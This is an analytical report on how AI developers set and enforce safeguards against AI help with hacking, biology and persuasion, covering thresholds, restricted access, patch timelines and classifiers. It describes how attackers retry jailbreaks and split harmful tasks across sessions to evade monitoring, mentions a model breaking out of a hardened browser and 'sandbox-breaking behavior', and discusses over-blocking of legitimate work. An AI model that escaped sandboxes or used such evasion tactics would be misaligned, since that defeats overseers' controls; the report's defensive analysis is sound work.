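By December 2026 the leading AI companies tightly controlled their models' help with hacking and biology, but placed few controls on persuasion, even though AI had already out-argued champion debaters. The order in which they acted didn't follow the speed of measured progress. They took precautions on biology first, in 2025, before anyone had shown that AI helped novices much in a laboratory. They imposed the heaviest restrictions on hacking in 2026, after the jump in models' hacking skill.

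### What triggers stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new agent that July. Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

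Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes one of the exercises behind it, in which teams wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees with the verdict but says Anthropic should explain what score would have changed it. METR made a similar complaint about OpenAI's biology threshold a year earlier.

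OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in hacking in February 2026. Seven months later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

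Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the software flaws used in that test during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, without any such threshold. According to the model's system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was meant to trigger safeguards, did not require the decision. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the model for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not for hacking.

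OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would address the risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still lists harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, possibly because it draws on the original 2023 version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic had outside groups test Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation, but the card's summary of risks under its scaling policy has no category for it.

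### Who could use Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Members include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*). Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. In June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026).

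The public got a model of this class only two months later, when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 sends requests on some risky topics to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI made a similar split in September, releasing Astra broadly but initially limiting its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow.

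Customers can apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Opus 5.5's safeguards responded to 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

| Access level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | — | Everyday secure programming | 50 of 50 |
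| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Not reported |

With Red Team access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Once a customer has this access, protection depends mostly on whether Anthropic chose the right customer and can spot misuse later. Anthropic therefore requires proof of authorised security work, limits the number of users and keeps records of what they do. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

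Restricted access can also fail. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview (TechRadar, *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*). Even when the rules work, they give AI companies power over the cybersecurity industry, because these companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

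The article on the Glasswing launch says Anthropic's approach had "elements of a publicity stunt" and compares it with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. But within weeks, AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. That makes restricting access easier to defend, even if Anthropic also benefited from the attention.

### How much a skill can grow between tests

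If a time horizon doubles every D months, it grows over an interval of I months by a factor of

2^(I/D).

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model released six months after the last test could handle tasks 2.4 times as long. Under the earlier estimate of eight months, it could handle tasks 1.7 times as long. The table also includes a rough estimate of 2.9 months for models that can use 50 million tokens per task.

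| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Longest interval that keeps growth below 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 4.7 months |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 2.7 months |
| 2.9 months | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 1.7 months |

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and wants new safeguards in place before they can handle ten-hour hacking tasks. If the length of task they can handle doubles every eight months, the developer should start preparing when it reaches about six hours, or about four hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

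Even that margin holds only if growth is smooth. Mythos Preview's leap in exploit writing came only two months after the release of Opus 4.6. Testing every major model would catch such a leap sooner than testing on a fixed schedule, but a test just before release may still be too late to protect the developer's own systems. For example, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

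No comparable doubling time exists for help in a laboratory. Active Site's trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and newer models had replaced the ones it tested by the time its results came out. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on written tests and expert exercises, which may not show what a novice could do.

Persuasion is much easier to test frequently. A useful comparison of two models costs a few thousand pounds, which a developer could afford for every major release. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why persuasion has so few thresholds.

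### The head start from restricted access

Restricted access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use an equally capable model. This head start ends, at the latest, when such a model becomes available without effective safeguards. If AISI's estimated open-weight lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, the head start that began on 7 April would have ended between early August and early November 2026.

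A leak, or a rival's closed model with weak safeguards, could end the lag sooner. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. But restricting a model might lengthen the lag if open-weight developers learn by training on closed models' outputs.

Finding flaws took up little of this time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public data by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. The figures date from 2 November, almost seven months after the launch.

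| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public register | 7,349 |
| Confirmed as real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the confirmed flaws were marked as fixed, partly because Anthropic had added 4,613 of the register's entries since September and maintainers had had little time to deal with them. But the rate was already low in September, when 202 of the register's 2,736 entries, or about 7%, were marked as fixed.

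People were the bottleneck in both reviewing possible flaws and fixing them. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Maintainers then had to write the patches. In May, Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unconfirmed reports to maintainers who asked for everything, which gets them the information sooner but gives them more to sort.

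Companies with their own security staff, such as Mozilla, seem to have made better use of the time. Anthropic says some Glasswing partners reported in a survey that they found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July. The Hacker News doesn't report how many they fixed, so this count doesn't show how much safer their software became.

### How long systems stay unpatched

A patch protects a system only once someone installs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* gives a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others. The data date from February 2026, before the surge in flaws found by AI. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports Microsoft's figures for different kinds of system.

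These medians allow a rough estimate of how many systems would still be exposed when a head start ends. Suppose that Mythos Preview finds a flaw on the first day, the maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch, and owners then install it at a constant rate. If the median time to install it is m days, the share of systems still unpatched t days after the patch comes out is

2^(−t/m).

| Type of flaw or system | Median time to patch | Unpatched after a four-month head start | Unpatched after seven months |
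|---|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | About two weeks | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Windows servers | Over a month | At least 8% | At least 1% |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | Up to 10 weeks or more | About 34% | About 14% |
| Known exploited flaws | 87 days | 42% | 20% |
| Other flaws | 107 days | 50% | 28% |
| Slowest network appliances | Over a year | At least 81% | At least 69% |

A head start of four to seven months is therefore long enough to protect most office computers but too short for much of the equipment that connects them. The estimates are optimistic, because maintainers had no patch ready for most of the flaws on Anthropic's register. Some owners also take far longer than the median. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that public-sector customers of the security company Detectify fixed only 8.3% of serious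 flaws within 90 days, while consumer goods companies fixed 46.2%. At a constant 8.3% every 90 days, half of the public-sector customers' flaws would still be open after about two years.

Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is announced. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. On average, exploitation began three days after the flaw became public, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). With a median patching time of 87 days, about 95% of systems would still be unpatched after a week. Finding flaws faster could therefore leave organisations that patch slowly worse off, at least for a while.

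Attackers use very few of the flaws that are disclosed. Microsoft counts about 2,000 exploited flaws among nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders can reduce their risk a lot by first patching flaws that give an intruder control of a system. But this may change if AI makes exploits easier to develop, because attackers could then use flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

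Patching can get faster. The average repair time among customers of the security company Synack fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Unlike access rules, faster patching also protects against attackers who use open-weight models.

### Removing knowledge before training

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks, and further training on as many as 300 million tokens of relevant text largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. This makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models, because it still works after release,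 when a developer can no longer monitor users or block requests.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that they found with a search tool. That may help explain why OpenAI saw little effect from filtering gpt-oss's training data, since the biology version of gpt-oss could search the web. The two projects also used different filters and models. Because the experiment used small models, it can't rule out that larger models could work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

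Filtering training data suits biology because much of the models' skill there seems to come from text. It suits hacking less well. Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits even though, by Anthropic's account, it never practised on hacking tasks. Removing published accounts of attacks might take away some known techniques, but a model that can debug complicated software can also find new flaws. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove much of the programming skill customers pay for.

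Persuasion would be even harder to filter out, because the facts that make AI persuasive also make it useful for ordinary questions. A platform that hosts political conversations could instead limit AI to human speed and message length. This wouldn't require changing the model, but it would make the AI less helpful.

### Classifiers, monitoring and retries

A classifier is a separate program that judges whether a request or answer is dangerous. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block exploit writing, penetration testing and most biology research. Anthropic sends blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so the user still gets an answer, but from a weaker model.

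Most of the people a classifier stops will be harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious sessions while flagging 5% of all sessions. It would stop more than 500 harmless sessions for each malicious one. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally strong protection. In this example, a 55% drop would leave about 240 harmless sessions stopped for each malicious one.

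Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, are also quick to check. Attackers can usually tell at once whether one has worked, and they can keep trying different ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

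Monitoring makes retries riskier. If each refusal also had a 20% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of ever succeeding from that account would fall to 32%. Identity checks then make it harder to open another account. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Attackers can respond by splitting a harmful task across several sessions, which Rapid7 has already seen, so OpenAI now monitors high-risk users across conversations. These safeguards require companies to keep and examine customers' data, and none of them work on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

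These safeguards can improve quickly. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking the newer one took experts 40 times as much effort. But by December 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, and some models were much better protected than others.

### Checks outside the model

In biology, an attacker may also have to get past the companies that make DNA to order, which can check the customer's identity and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. Unlike a classifier, this screening works whichever model gave the advice. Active Site's trial didn't test this barrier, because the organisers supplied the materials. But an attacker can order from whichever company screens least carefully, and screening can't stop someone who already has the equipment and skill to make DNA.

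The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study estimated that the annual risk would be 1.5% once AI matched a top team of virologists. They thought mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would together reduce it to 0.4%, almost as low as without such AI. These estimates are opinions, and the experts had misjudged AI's progress in virology.

Fraud has a similar checkpoint, because money usually passes through a bank or payment company, which can decline a suspicious transaction. Political persuasion has no such checkpoint, since nobody can or should approve a change of opinion before it takes effect. Safeguards against it have to come from limits on how people use AI and from telling listeners who is trying to persuade them.

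### Skills that are hard to measure

If companies wait for test scores to rise before adding safeguards, they may neglect dangerous skills that nobody measures well, or act on them too late. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has tracked a risk only if it is measurable and meets other conditions. The same problem exists within hacking, where few tests cover stealth or the choice of targets.

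The argument against imposing safeguards without evidence of danger is that they can also do harm. A biologist who asks Fable 5.2 for help may get an answer from a weaker model or have to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's checks can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that have little to do with hacking. These harms are hard to measure because nobody counts the experiments that researchers abandon or the flaws that defenders don't find as a result. The caution over GPT-2's release may have been excessive, since society adapted to much more capable successors.

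This argument is stronger against blocking than against testing. Regular tests of persuasion would cost little and wouldn't interrupt anyone's work, so the lack of proof that AI has caused great harm is a poor reason not to run them. The evidence for strict blocks is weaker, because most of AI's measured effect on political opinions fades within months.

The case for acting early is stronger in biology. The trial with novices didn't rule out that AI doubled their chances of success, and an epidemic can't be undone. Blocking most biology research for unverified users is still a heavy restriction to base on that evidence. Anthropic's programme for verified life scientists eases the burden on researchers if approval is quick, and screening DNA orders adds protection without stopping anyone from asking questions.

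Whatever the field, developers could say publicly in advance which results would lead them to add or remove a safeguard. Without such a rule, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 or OpenAI's on gpt-oss followed from the evidence. Researchers whose work is blocked could also use the rule to argue that a restriction is no longer necessary.
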